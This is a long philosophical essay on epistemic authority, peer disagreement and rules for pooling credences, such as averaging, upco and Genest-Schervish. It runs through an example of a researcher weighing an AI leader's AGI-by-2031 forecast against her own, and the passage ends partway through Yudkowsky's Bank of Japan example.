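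Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief works like the colleague's remark. It gives the layperson a reason to adopt the belief, and typically also a reason to think that the belief comes from a better assessment of the evidence they already had. Once they know that, they should stop relying directly on their own assessment.

This explains why you shouldn't count evidence again once the authority has considered it. If a doctor who knows a patient's family history puts the chance of a disease at 30%, the patient shouldn't use that history to raise the figure.

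The defence depends on the authority having already considered the layperson's evidence, and Grundmann says that experts typically have. But even then, your assessment can carry some information. If you and a better mathematician add up the same column of figures and get different totals, you should be a little less confident in the mathematician's total than if your totals had matched.

Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, objects that if you have reasons for a belief and don't use them, you are no longer justified in the way you hold it. She proposes instead that you can base the belief on your own reasons as well as on the authority's word. Her objection is a problem for Zagzebski's version, where good reasons go unused. It is less of a problem for the defeater version, since Fred does nothing wrong when he stops relying on how the widgets look.

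Philosophers are still developing the defeater version. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) treats expert testimony as a higher-order defeater, meaning evidence about how well you have judged your other evidence. He replies to the ten most common objections to preemption and tries to show that people can defer in this way and still think for themselves.

### Blind trust and the 4,000 pills

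Suppose your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. If the doctor's word has replaced all your own reasons, you seem to have no reason left to object. Zagzebski, who invented the example, replies that you are surer that you shouldn't take so many pills than you are that the doctor is a good guide to your health, so you should stop treating the doctor as an authority.

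Lackey thinks this reply concedes the point. The advice seems crazy to you only because you compare it with other things you know, and preemption was supposed to rule out that comparison. She also doubts that followers will reject an authority when they should. A pastor might teach that women are morally inferior to men. This may not seem outrageous to someone who grew up in his church and judges everything by its teaching. On Zagzebski's account, it may even be rational for that person to believe it.

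One answer to the charge of blind trust is that the requirement can be read as forbidding only a combination of attitudes, in which you regard someone as the better judge of a claim but reject their judgement of it. You can then comply either by deferring or by changing your mind about who judges better, so you don't have to accept whatever they say. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you might think there was a 1 in 200 chance that you had misjudged the doctor, and far less than a one in a million chance that so many pills could be good for you. In that case, you should change your mind about the doctor.

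This answers the charge, but it concedes that what you already believe about a claim can help decide whether someone is an authority on it. If you are unsure who is the better judge, you are also back to weighing the expert's opinion against your own. Suppose the researcher is 95% sure that the leader is the better judge of whether AGI will arrive by 2031, and she gives his estimate a weight of 95% and her own 5%. She ends up at 76.5%, not his 80%, because her own opinion still counts. It would count for nothing only if she were certain that he was the better judge.

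Grundmann doesn't think Zagzebski's reply works either. He thinks the authority's word screens off only your domain-specific reasons, such as a layperson's own ideas about medicine, so you can still use everything else. You need no medical knowledge to work out that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second, which nobody could swallow. His view might also let you correct Alice's 75% to 70%, because what you know about her record isn't a reason about the weather.

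But Grundmann doesn't want people to reject every expert claim that seems absurd. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer and held at an even height all the way round, it would be about 1.9 metres off the ground. Most people guess almost nothing. A layperson who rejected whatever sounded absurd would be wrong about this and much of physics. Similarly, with AGI, someone who finds the leader's 80% ridiculous but can say no more than that hasn't yet given a reason to reject it.

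Both defences work better against mistaken experts than against dishonest ones. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises the further problem of experts who prey on those who trust them. Such an expert would benefit if victims set aside their own reasons for suspicion, and the expert's lies needn't sound absurd.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey instead treats experts as advisers, whose word is always one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Her model is the expert witness in a trial, where each side may call its own expert and the jurors have to reach a verdict on all the evidence. There would be little point in having jurors if an expert's word replaced their own reasons.

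An adviser should also be able to explain and defend a judgement. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose colleague reads a patient's scans and tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The colleague is reliable, so Matilda may well know the diagnosis is correct. Lackey still thinks it would be wrong for her simply to announce it to the patient, because she couldn't answer his questions. A leader in AI could be in Matilda's position if his 80% came from a colleague he trusts. The number might be good, but the researcher could learn nothing by questioning him.

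Lackey argues that people can have evidence that an expert is reliable even when they know too little to assess the expert's answer. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue, for example, may have strong enough evidence of the scientist's reliability to settle what they believe. Treating an expert as an adviser can therefore lead to the same belief as treating them as an authority in ordinary cases. The difference matters more when something goes wrong. If you later lose faith in someone you treated as an authority, you may have ignored years of other evidence and have little to fall back on.

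The views also differ when experts disagree. If two authorities contradict each other and each one's word replaces your reasons, it is unclear what you should believe. A defender of replacement could say that the two judgements cancel out, so you should suspend judgement, or that you should follow the better expert. On Lackey's view, you can weigh both. She adds that even if you can't tell which expert is more reliable, you can tell who explains the issues more clearly and listens better. That may be a good way to choose a teacher, but a forecaster who explains clearly and listens well can still give bad probabilities.

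Christoph Jäger's objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) is mainly about understanding, especially in cases where you and the authority already agree. Suppose the researcher has spent years working out why AGI by 2031 is unlikely, and then learns that someone she regards as an authority thinks so too. Under preemption, she should replace all her reasons with the fact that the authority agrees. Jäger calls this Hobbesian. He prefers a Socratic authority, who also helps you see how much weight each of your own reasons deserves, so that you understand the subject better.

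Zagzebski can reply that the researcher still has her old reasons and can go on studying them, but doesn't base her belief on them. That partly protects her understanding, but it doesn't explain why her confidence should stay at the authority's level when the two agree. In the numerical example, your confidence should rise from 90% to 95% when you would have given the same answer.

### A researcher is not a layperson

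Most of the examples in this debate involve a layperson and a professional, and preemption is most plausible there. The numerical example shows why. Suppose again that the authority is right 90% of the time and says "yes", and that your mistakes are independent of the authority's. How confident you should be then depends on how reliable you are:

| How often you are right | Your credence if you would have said "no" | Your credence if you would have said "yes" |
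|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 55% | 88% | 92% |
| 70% | 79% | 95% |
| 85% | 61% | 98% |

Someone who does no better than a coin toss should adopt the authority's number exactly. Someone who is right 55% of the time would lose very little by doing the same, but someone who is right 85% of the time would lose a lot. The researcher knows her field well, so she is probably nearer the bottom of the table than the top, although nobody has a long enough record on AGI to say where. If she trained in the leader's laboratory and learned to think about AI as he does, her disagreement may deserve less weight than the table suggests.

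Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, extends preemption even to disagreements between epistemic peers, so closeness in competence doesn't settle the matter for everyone. A researcher who rejects preemption still can't just ignore the leader. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what we owe to people who are better placed to know, if their word doesn't replace our evidence. On the numbers in the table, we owe them a good deal. Even at 85%, someone who would have said "no" should still think the authority's "yes" is more likely to be right.

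The leader's authority may also be narrower than his reputation. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) distinguishes a person's expertise from their authority on a particular question, which depends on whether their belief about that question is well founded. So the researcher should probably take the leader's word for how well an unreleased system did in his tests, even if she expected a different result. But on the supply of chips, or on whether such systems will amount to AGI by the end of 2031, his view is one more piece of evidence for her to weigh.

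Even where the researcher takes the leader's word, she needn't do so for good. Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, notes that a person may defer temporarily, until she can look into the matter herself. A layperson may never get that chance with a medical diagnosis, but the researcher can run her own tests when the system is released. She will then have reasons of her own that the leader has not yet considered.

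## How far should you move towards someone who disagrees?

Suppose the researcher decides that the leader is her epistemic peer on when AGI will arrive. She then has no reason to let his judgement replace hers, but she can't ignore his 80% estimate either. Philosophers have mostly asked whether she may give her own reasoning extra weight because it is hers. The rule she uses to combine the two estimates matters at least as much, because even if she treats him as an equal, different rules can leave her anywhere from 31% to 80%.

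### The equal weight view

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes a case in which you and four friends agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split it evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One of your friends does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. Christensen thinks you clearly should become less confident in $43. If the two of you are equally good at arithmetic and equally sober, you have no reason to think the mistake is more likely to be hers.

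Elga defends the general rule, which he calls the equal weight view. If you count someone as a peer, you should give her conclusions the same weight as your own. In his main argument, you and your friend disagree about 100 sums. If you think you have a 70% chance of being right each time and she has a 30% chance, you will conclude that you got about 70 right and she got about 30. You would then conclude that you are much better at arithmetic than she is, without anyone having checked a single answer. Elga thinks this is absurd, and I can't see how someone who defends giving your own view extra weight could make it look reasonable.

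The view also seems to have unwelcome consequences. Your peers take many different positions on most controversial questions, so you might have to suspend judgement about nearly all of politics and philosophy. And if 99 peers have thought about a question, your own careful work on it seems to count for only a hundredth of the total, so you might do about as well by polling them instead.

Elga denies that the view makes people this spineless. In a real controversy, people usually disagree about many connected questions too, and you can take those into account when you decide whether someone is a peer. The researcher might think the leader is also wrong about chip supply and about how much larger models will improve, which would give her a reason not to count him as a peer. But those questions are disputed too, and he could use her answers to them to conclude that she isn't his peer.

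### Kelly's reply: the evidence still counts

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out what the evidence supports. Suppose the restaurant bill was $179. With the tip it comes to $214.80, and a fifth of that is $42.96, so your $43 was right. You and your friend saw the same figures, but only your answer follows from them. In a 2005 paper quoted in Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2019), Kelly argues that how well each person evaluated the evidence is relevant to whose judgement deserves credit, and that this is where the two people differ.

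Suppose the leader believes something at 80% and the researcher at 10%, and the evidence they share supports 10%. If they split the difference, both go to 45%. They would also go to 45% if the evidence supported 80%, or 3%, so once they have announced their opinions, the evidence no longer affects where they end up. Kelly thinks the researcher should count both the evidence and the fact that a competent person read it differently. If she read it correctly, she can stay closer to 10% than to 80%.

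Kelly is right that good reasoning doesn't become worthless when someone disagrees with it. But his advice is hard to follow, because the person who reasoned badly usually feels just as sure. Your friend would also have said that her answer followed from the figures. In the restaurant, you can settle the disagreement with a calculator. The researcher and the leader have no such check for AGI, so the closest they can come is to go through their reasons together and look for mistakes.

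### Judging the other person without using the disputed answer

To apply the equal weight view, you need to judge how reliable the other person is without relying on your own answer to the disputed question. Philosophers call this requirement Independence. Without it, the researcher could argue that the right answer is about 10%, that the leader gave 80%, and that he is therefore a bad forecaster whom she can ignore. He could dismiss her in the same way.

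In Elga's exact formulation, which *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* quotes, you ask how likely the claim would have seemed before you thought it through, supposing that you and your adviser would evaluate it in the way you now know you did. So the researcher can count the fact that she spent a year on her forecast and he spent a weekend on his, if that is what happened, but not her conclusion that AGI by 2031 is unlikely.

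Critics object that Independence stops you from dismissing even absurd claims. In an example of Lackey's, a woman adds two and two while working out with her colleague Harry how many people from their department will be at a conference. Harry, who has never shown any sign of unreliability, replies that two plus two does not equal four. If she has to set aside her own reasoning about the sum, she seems to have no grounds for trusting herself more than Harry. But surely she shouldn't become less confident that two plus two is four.

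A defender of Independence can answer that she has grounds for dismissing Harry that don't use the sum as a premise. Before the conversation, she could have predicted that anyone who denied something so obvious would probably be joking or unwell. She knows she isn't joking, and she can be fairly sure she is well. Similarly, Elga says he would conclude that his weather forecaster was crazy if she became confident that it would rain eggplants.

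This reply doesn't help the researcher much. People who deny simple arithmetic are nearly always joking or confused, but many well-informed people disagree about AGI by large margins. Finding the leader's 80% strange therefore gives her very little evidence about whether he is reliable.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Economists have an apparently stronger result. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" under certain conditions. They must have the same credence in a claim if:

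- they started with the same probabilities for everything (a common prior);
- each has updated correctly on whatever evidence they have seen;
- their current credences are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's credence in a claim is 70% and Ben's is 40%. Consider every situation compatible with what is common knowledge between them. Anna may have seen different evidence in different situations, but her credence is 70% in all of them, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over everything she might have seen therefore gives the claim a prior probability of 70% within this set of situations. The same argument for Ben gives 40%. But they have the same prior, so the probability can't be both.

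The theorem applies even if Anna and Ben share none of their evidence. But the probability they agree on may then be much worse than the one they could have reached by sharing it. Suppose two fair coins have been tossed, and Anna has seen one and Ben the other. They want to know whether the coins match. Both put the probability at 50%, and this is common knowledge, so they would learn nothing by repeating their numbers. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer.

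Real researchers rarely meet these conditions. The common prior is probably the least realistic of them, because people come to AI forecasting with different assumptions about how quickly technologies usually develop. Common knowledge is missing too. The researcher has read the leader's 80% in an interview, but the leader may never have heard her 10%, and he certainly doesn't know how she reacted to his number. To get common knowledge, they would need a long exchange in which each gave a new number after hearing the other's. Each would also have to be sure that the other was honest and was updating correctly, which is hard if the leader chooses some of his words to influence governments.

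So both of them may be rational even if they still disagree, and they can use the theorem to look for the reason. For instance, if they have talked at length and trust each other's honesty and reasoning, they probably started with different assumptions.

### Three ways to combine 80% and 10%

Many philosophers have taken equal weight to mean splitting the difference. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, think it only requires symmetry, so that the result would be the same if you and your peer swapped numbers. Three common rules all have this property:

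| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.45 | 45% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds | √(4 × 1/9) = 2/3, or odds of 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Multiply the odds | 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, or odds of 4 to 9 | 31% |

Easwaran and colleagues call the last rule upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If the two credences are p and q, it gives:

pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

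Averaging is the simplest rule, but the result depends on the order in which you consult your peers and whether you consult them together. Suppose you are at 30% and have two peers, one at 50% and one at 80%. If you average with the first and then with the second, you end at 60%. In the opposite order you end at 52.5%, and if you average with both at once you end at 53.3%. You could avoid this by keeping count of everyone you have consulted on every question, but few people do.

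Averaging also can't make you more confident than the more confident of the two people. In Christensen's example, a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is correct, and an equally qualified colleague works it out separately and is 96% confident. The average is 96.5%, so the doctor would become slightly less confident after a colleague had confirmed the answer. The geometric mean has the same problem. Upco raises the doctor's confidence to about 99.9%, an effect Easwaran and colleagues call synergy.

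You get Upco by treating a peer's credence as evidence and making a simple assumption about the peer's reliability. Suppose the leader rounds his credences to the nearest 10%. The researcher thinks the leader's chance of giving a number is proportional to that number if AGI is coming by 2031, and proportional to 100% minus that number if it isn't. On that assumption, he has an 8 in 55 chance of saying 80% if it is coming and a 2 in 55 chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds go from 1:9 to 4:9. If she has a better estimate of the ratio, such as the 3 used earlier, she should use that instead.

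Easwaran and colleagues offer upco as a shortcut, not a replacement for the full calculation, which quickly becomes impossible to do by hand. For just two claims and two peers who report in steps of 10%, you would need a credence in each of more than 300,000 possibilities.

Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* gives another argument for upco. Suppose you are 40% confident of something and are about to read two newspaper columns that bear on it. It shouldn't matter which you read first, even if your new opinion goes on to affect your views on other matters. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that upco is the only standard rule that guarantees this. If one columnist is 80% confident, upco would take you from 40% to about 73% when you read that column, whereas averaging would take you to 60%.

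But upco gives a badly wrong answer in a simple case. Suppose two people each think a fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on six. Their odds are 1 to 5, so upco gives 1 to 25, or less than 4%. They agree and have learned nothing new, so they should stay at 1 in 6, as they would with either of the other rules.

### Where each person started

Upco fails for the die because it treats both people as if they had started at 50% and then found evidence against a six. In fact, they started at 1 in 6 and haven't found any evidence. If two people share a starting point, you can correct for this by dividing by their starting odds:

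combined odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ shared starting odds

For the die, this is 1/5 × 1/5 ÷ 1/5, which gives 1/5, or a probability of 1 in 6 as it should.

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show when this calculation gives exactly the credence you would have if you had both people's evidence. The two people must agree about how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Their evidence must also be independent in the sense that, if you knew whether the claim was true, learning what one person saw would give you no further information about what the other saw.

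If the leader and the researcher meet these conditions, the answer depends entirely on where they started:

| Shared starting credence | Leader's evidence multiplies the odds by | Researcher's evidence multiplies the odds by | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1/9 | 31% |
| 25% | 12 | 1/3 | 57% |
| 10% | 36 | 1 | 80% |
| 5% | 76 | 2.1 | 89% |

If they both started at 10%, the researcher's evidence hasn't moved her at all, while the leader's has moved him a long way. She has no evidence that counts against his, so she should move to 80%. If they started at 5%, she has also found some evidence that AGI is coming by 2031, and they should both end up *above* 80%.

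The starting point also explains why upco's result can change when you divide up the possibilities differently. Suppose you split the future into four periods: up to the end of 2031, two later decades, and everything after that. The leader spreads his remaining 20% equally over the last three periods, and the researcher does the same with her 90%. If you apply upco to the four periods, AGI by 2031 gets 57% instead of 31%. This matches the second row of the table, because treating the four periods as equally likely at the start gives each 25%.

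In practice, the leader and the researcher may have started with different odds. She can then divide his current odds by *his* starting odds to find how far his evidence moved him. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that people often tell us this when they say they used to think one thing and have gradually come to think another. Suppose the leader was at 40% before he saw his evidence and is now at 80%. His odds have gone from 2:3 to 4:1, a factor of 6, so hers should go from 1:9 to 6:9, which is 40%. But if he has been at 80% since he first thought about the question, his evidence has a factor of 1, and she can stay at 10%.

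She might still want to move if she thinks his original hunch was a good one. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest that you can sometimes treat a person's initial reasoning as if it were data they collected. In that case, she shouldn't divide out his starting point, and she would end at 31%. Either way, asking the leader what he used to think and what changed his mind would be more useful than asking him for a more precise version of his 80%.

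A third person who trusts both of them has a similar problem. Suppose a funder would adopt the leader's 80% if he heard only from the leader, and the researcher's 10% if he heard only from her. Pettigrew and Weisberg describe a 1995 theorem which shows that, unless he is certain the two will never disagree, he can't consistently plan to take the average when he hears from both, even though averaging seems natural.

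The reason is that, after adopting the leader's 80%, the funder should expect to be at 80% on average once he hears from the researcher too. If he plans to average their two numbers, he must therefore expect hers to be 80% on average as well. The same must hold for every number either of them might give, whichever of them he hears from first, and that is possible only if they always give the same number. He can avoid the problem by dividing out the starting point. If all three of them started at 25% and the evidence is independent, he should end at 57%.

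### When the average is about right

Averaging is nearly right for some kinds of evidence, though the table might suggest that it is always a mistake. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and the leader and the researcher start out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely. Each tosses it 8 times in private. The leader gets 7 heads and the researcher gets none. On their starting assumption, the probability that the next toss lands heads is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. His credence is therefore 80% (8/10) and hers is 10% (1/10). If they shared their results, they would have 7 heads in 16 tosses, and both would be at 44% (8/18). Averaging gives 45%, which is almost exactly right, while upco's 31% is much too low.

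Upco fails here because the two sets of tosses aren't independent in the way it needs. They are evidence about the next toss only because they are evidence about the coin's bias, and each set is also evidence about what the other is likely to contain. Pettigrew and Weisberg limit their result for this reason. Upco does add up the evidence if people report their opinions about the bias itself. In their main example, one person gets 5 heads in 20 tosses and another gets 15. Averaging their probabilities for each possible bias gives a result with two humps, as if the coin were probably biased one way or the other. Upco gives a single hump around one half, which is what 20 heads in 40 tosses supports.

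I think forecasts of AGI resemble both cases in some ways. If the leader and the researcher have each estimated the rate of AI progress from different data, and the outcome would still be uncertain even if they knew the true rate, an answer near 45% may be sensible. But if the leader has seen an unreleased system that already does most of what their definition of AGI requires, his evidence bears more directly on the outcome, and multiplying the odds is likely to give a more accurate answer.

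The geometric mean is better suited to people who have the same evidence but disagree about how strong it is. Suppose each of them has misjudged the odds by some factor, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The natural compromise is then the odds that differ from both of theirs by the same factor. Here those odds are 2 to 3, or 40%, which is 6 times lower than the leader's odds and 6 times higher than the researcher's.

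### When the evidence overlaps

Mulligan mainly criticises upco for ignoring how much two people's judgements depend on each other. He imagines three professional gamblers who have been equally successful at picking horses. Two of them judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system. Each is 80% confident that a horse called Judy's Lightning will win. If one of the first two learns that the third agrees, she should become more confident, because a different method has given the same answer. If she learns only that the other person with her own method agrees, her confidence should hardly change. Upco raises it to 94% in both cases.

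He thinks this makes upco useless in practice, because real people almost never have completely independent evidence. Weather forecasters look at the same radar, and jurors hear the same testimony. That seems too strong to me, since upco can be a useful shortcut when the overlap is small. But two people in the same field of AI research probably share much of their evidence, and the overlap can be even larger when many people in a community have learned their views from one another.

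Easwaran and colleagues suggest adjusting upco by giving each peer a weight, which becomes an exponent on that peer's odds. Mulligan objects that this can give strange results when the weights also represent competence. Suppose you are at 40%, and someone you consider better than you is at 70%. If you give her a weight of 2, you end at 78%, higher than either of you. He thinks you should never end up more confident than she is. I don't think that is always true, as the doctors show, but he is right to be suspicious of the weight, because squaring someone's odds treats her as underconfident, which is different from treating her as well informed.

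He prefers a rule from the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish. For one other person, it is:

new credence = c + λ(q − μ)

Here c is your current credence, q is the number the other person gives, and μ is the number you expected them to give on average. The weight λ is how much they can tell you that you don't already know. In the horse race, the gambler expects her fellow horse-watcher to say 80%, so she learns nothing when he does. She expects the mathematician to say only 40% and gives him a λ of 0.3, so when he says 80%, she raises her credence from 80% to 92%.

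How far the researcher should move depends a lot on what she expected the leader to say. Suppose her probability is 10% and she expected his to be about 10% as well. With a λ of 0.5, she moves to 45% when he says 80%, the same as if she had averaged their two numbers. But suppose he has been optimistic for years, and she expected him to say 60%. Then λ can be at most 1/6, because a larger λ would put her probability below zero if he said 0%. When he says 80%, she can move only to about 13%.

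She can use this calculation only if 10% is her all-things-considered view, because her independent impression doesn't yet count his years of optimism.

Mulligan argues that the same rule can explain why we react differently to the restaurant bill and to Harry. A λ of about 0.5 gives your friend equal weight on the bill, while λ is close to zero for Harry because nobody has special insight into whether two plus two is four. I find this more convincing than one policy for all disagreements. But the rule doesn't include a way to choose λ, and people who disagree about how much weight a leader deserves will choose different values.

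### Can the same evidence support both numbers?

So far, the leader and the researcher have disagreed because they had different evidence or because someone made a mistake. Permissivists think that two people with exactly the same evidence can sometimes disagree and both be rational. According to the uniqueness thesis, this is impossible because any body of evidence makes only one attitude rational.

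The gap between 80% and 10% could come from different starting points. Suppose the leader started at 50% and the researcher at about 2.7%, or odds of 1 to 36. They then saw the same evidence and agreed that it was 4 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2031 as if it isn't. His odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%, and hers to 4 to 36, or 10%. Neither would have made a mistake in updating. A permissivist can say that both are rational, provided both starting points were reasonable, while a defender of uniqueness has to say that at least one of them started in the wrong place.

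Meacham's *Deference and Uniqueness* examines an argument for uniqueness by Daniel Greco and Brian Hedden, based on how we defer to one another. They think that if you judge someone's belief to be rational, and you have no relevant evidence that they lack, you should adopt it. If you judged that two people with the same evidence as you rationally held opposite beliefs, you would have to adopt both beliefs, which is impossible. Greco and Hedden conclude that the two beliefs can't both be rational.

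Meacham objects that the argument moves from what is *permitted* to what is *required*. Suppose you have to bet on a fair coin at even odds. Heads and tails are both acceptable choices, but you don't have to choose both. Similarly, a permissivist can think that the leader's 80% is a rational response to the evidence without being required to share it. This seems right to me. The principle looks plausible mainly because, when we call someone's belief rational, we often also mean that it is likely to be accurate.

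Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz have a more practical argument. People pressure one another to be rational, and Dogramaci and Horowitz think the best explanation is that this pressure lets us divide up the work of gathering evidence. If everyone responds to evidence in the one correct way, you can rely on other people's conclusions without checking how they reached them.

Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that you shouldn't always adopt another person's conclusion, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose polls have made you 70% confident that a party will win an election, and someone else is 80% confident. You should move to 80% if she has seen your polls and some others, but above 80% if her polls are entirely different from yours.

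They also show that people can share the work without starting from the same place. You only need to know the other person's starting point so that you can divide it out. A shared starting point might be convenient, but it could be a convention, like driving on the same side of the road.

Permissivism gives the researcher some room to differ from the leader, but less than it might seem. To stay at 10% on permissivist grounds, she would need to know that he has no evidence she lacks and that their whole disagreement comes from their different starting points. She would also need some reason to think that her starting point is at least as likely as his to lead to accurate forecasts. If people who started with low probabilities for fast technological change have usually been wrong, she should take that into account, even if her starting at 2.7% was rational.

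## Is it presumptuous to trust your own judgement against experts?

If the researcher stays far below the leader's 80%, she seems to be claiming that she judges the evidence better than he does. Some people think such claims are nearly always presumptuous. In 2017, Gregory Lewis, who researches biological risks (and is not the Lewis of the Principal Principle), defended what he calls epistemic modesty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on decision theory and AI, attacked it the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. They disagree more about whether an outsider can tell when the experts have gone wrong than about how much experts know.

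### Lewis's case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives the hypothetical example of a mother who plans to bet against Google's shares because she is sure they will crash. Her family could argue with her about Google. They could also point out that she would be betting against hedge funds with better information, and that most day traders make little money. These last two points are about how often people in her position turn out to be right, rather than about Google.

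Nearly everyone agrees that such points should count for something, but Lewis thinks your credence in nearly any claim should follow the balance of opinion among your epistemic peers and superiors. He would give your own conviction no more weight than one other peer's. As a rough guide, he suggests finding the group of experts who ought to know, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't.

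His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees, and they argue about whether a tree is an oak until each knows all of the other's reasons. Adam still thinks the chance that it's an oak is 80%, and Beatrice thinks it's 40%. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally reliable, so he should say 60%. Over 10,000 such disagreements, he would do better by splitting the difference than by leaning towards either of them. Adam also knows that they are equally reliable, and the fact that one of the estimates is his own isn't evidence about the tree, so he should say 60% too.

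Adam knows his own reasons and Oliver doesn't, but Lewis replies that Adam's 80% already takes them into account. If Adam moves to 60% and then edges back up because the leaves look convincing, he has counted the leaves as evidence twice.

This is a good argument about Adam, whom Lewis defines as Beatrice's equal on this question. It is harder to apply to real people, who have to work out whether they are equals. Lewis also admits that straight averaging isn't quite the right rule, and hopes that a better one would give similar results. But even the symmetrical rules give results ranging from 31% to 45% for the leader and the researcher.

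Lewis's second argument is based on the accuracy of crowds. If many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average is usually closer than almost any single guess. When the errors are independent and centred on the truth, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. He expects credences to behave similarly.

The benefit of a crowd depends heavily on that independence. If the guessers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 guesses is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and adding more people makes almost no difference. Because AI researchers' evidence overlaps so much, a large majority among them may be weaker evidence than it seems.

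With superiors, Lewis thinks you should move nearly all the way. If your brain is a sundial and the expert's is an atomic clock, you learn nothing about the time from the sundial once you have read the clock. He is just as strict about the usual excuses for disagreeing:

- **A decisive argument.** A student learns in a first economics course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, and then discovers that economists are divided about it. They all took that course too, so they presumably know something the student doesn't.
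- **Biased experts.** Lewis asks, "How are you better?" Political bias may affect economists, but it affects amateurs as well, and the economists still know more economics.
- **Private evidence.** As with Elga's gurus, you should believe what you expect the experts would believe if they had your evidence. Lewis adds a discount, because people overrate their own discoveries.

### Does modesty defeat itself?

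Someone who is modest about their own judgement should presumably also be modest about whether such modesty is right. Lewis, who recommends this modesty, says that views like his are in the minority among epistemologists and among his more intelligent friends. So it seems that anyone who followed his advice would defer to them and stop following it.

He offers what he calls incomplete defences. One is that his opponents may be claiming only that you are entitled to stand firm, not that you will be more accurate if you do. He concedes that this helps him only a little, since a modest person should also ask whether other people care only about accuracy. Another is that many theories run into trouble when applied to themselves, including theories about how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is true. In the end he proposes being modest about everything except the rules of modesty.

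That exception looks convenient, but it doesn't justify many others. Modesty would be inconsistent without it, which isn't true of an exception for AGI forecasts.

The objection may also lead a modest person to a moderate position instead of making her abandon modesty. Suppose the researcher's own opinion is that she should give other people's views all of the weight, while everyone else thinks she should give them none. If she follows them completely, she must give their views no weight, which removes her reason for following them. But she can consistently give them half. Giving their views half the weight on how much to defer puts her midway between her 100% and their 0%, which is the 50% she is using. If her own opinion had been that others deserve half the weight, the consistent answer would be a third. Lewis allows that a proper solution might favour an intermediate view like these.

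### Who would discover anything?

If everyone deferred, nobody would look for the evidence that experts have missed. Lewis answers this objection by distinguishing an independent impression (credence "by my lights") from an all-things-considered view (credence "all things considered"). The researcher can develop her own model, argue publicly for 10%, and still think she is probably mistaken. Her work is worth doing because a few of the many people with unusual models will turn out to be right.

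He also thinks people should usually publish their impressions and keep their modest views to themselves. Suppose Adam starts at 80% and Beatrice and Charlie each start at 40%, an average of 53%. If Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing Adam and reports only that number, anyone who averages the three will get 60%, because they will have counted Adam's opinion one and a half times.

In a passage that Lewis quotes, the economist Scott Sumner compares himself to a worker ant nudging his profession towards the truth, but says that if he became dictator he should carry out the consensus policy rather than his own. Writing for the economics site Econlib in 2017, Sumner called himself one tiny component of the "wisdom of crowds". He noted that markets are efficient only because each trader is willing to take a fresh look.

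This shows that modesty needn't stop progress, but modesty may be hard to live by. Few people want to spend ten years on a theory they think is probably wrong. Lewis accepts that people may have to be overconfident to do the best science, and suggests that their communities should try to limit the harm that overconfidence does.

### Would the system have found the right answer?

Yudkowsky thinks people should start by asking whether anyone had both the incentive and the power to get the answer right, rather than how impressive they are compared with the experts.

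Yudkowsky begins with the joke about an economist who won't pick up a $20 note because, if it were real, someone would already have taken it. Leaving the note would be silly on a quiet street, but one that has apparently been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake or glued down. Share prices are like the station floor, because thousands of skilled people are looking for mistakes and anyone who finds a large one can make a fortune by correcting it. He thinks you should therefore distrust your own reasoning about share prices, however good it seems.

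Mistakes can survive where nobody gains by fixing them. Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book *Inadequate Equilibria* in 2017, describes its position on prestigious institutions as a middle ground between excessive respect and the cynicism of most outsiders. He adds that people who claim to detect such failures should have decent evidence that they are better than average at it.

People have fairly weak incentives to correct errors in AGI forecasts. Investors can profit from a correct view about chip companies, but no large market lets them bet on the date of AGI and collect soon afterwards. A leader may also gain funding or attention from a striking forecast long before anyone can check it. So it wouldn't be very surprising if the leader's 80% were badly wrong, or if the researcher's 10% were, since nobody pays her for accuracy. By looking at incentives, she can learn how much to trust the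 leader's number, but she can't tell whether it is too high or too low unless the incentives favour one direction.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating far too little money. He is not an economist and relied on bloggers, including Sumner, whose arguments and past predictions had impressed him. Only the Bank could change the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who understood the mistake couldn't make money from it, because share prices already reflected it. Yudkowsky concluded that the Bank could keep making an obvious error even if it was costing Japan trillions of dollars.

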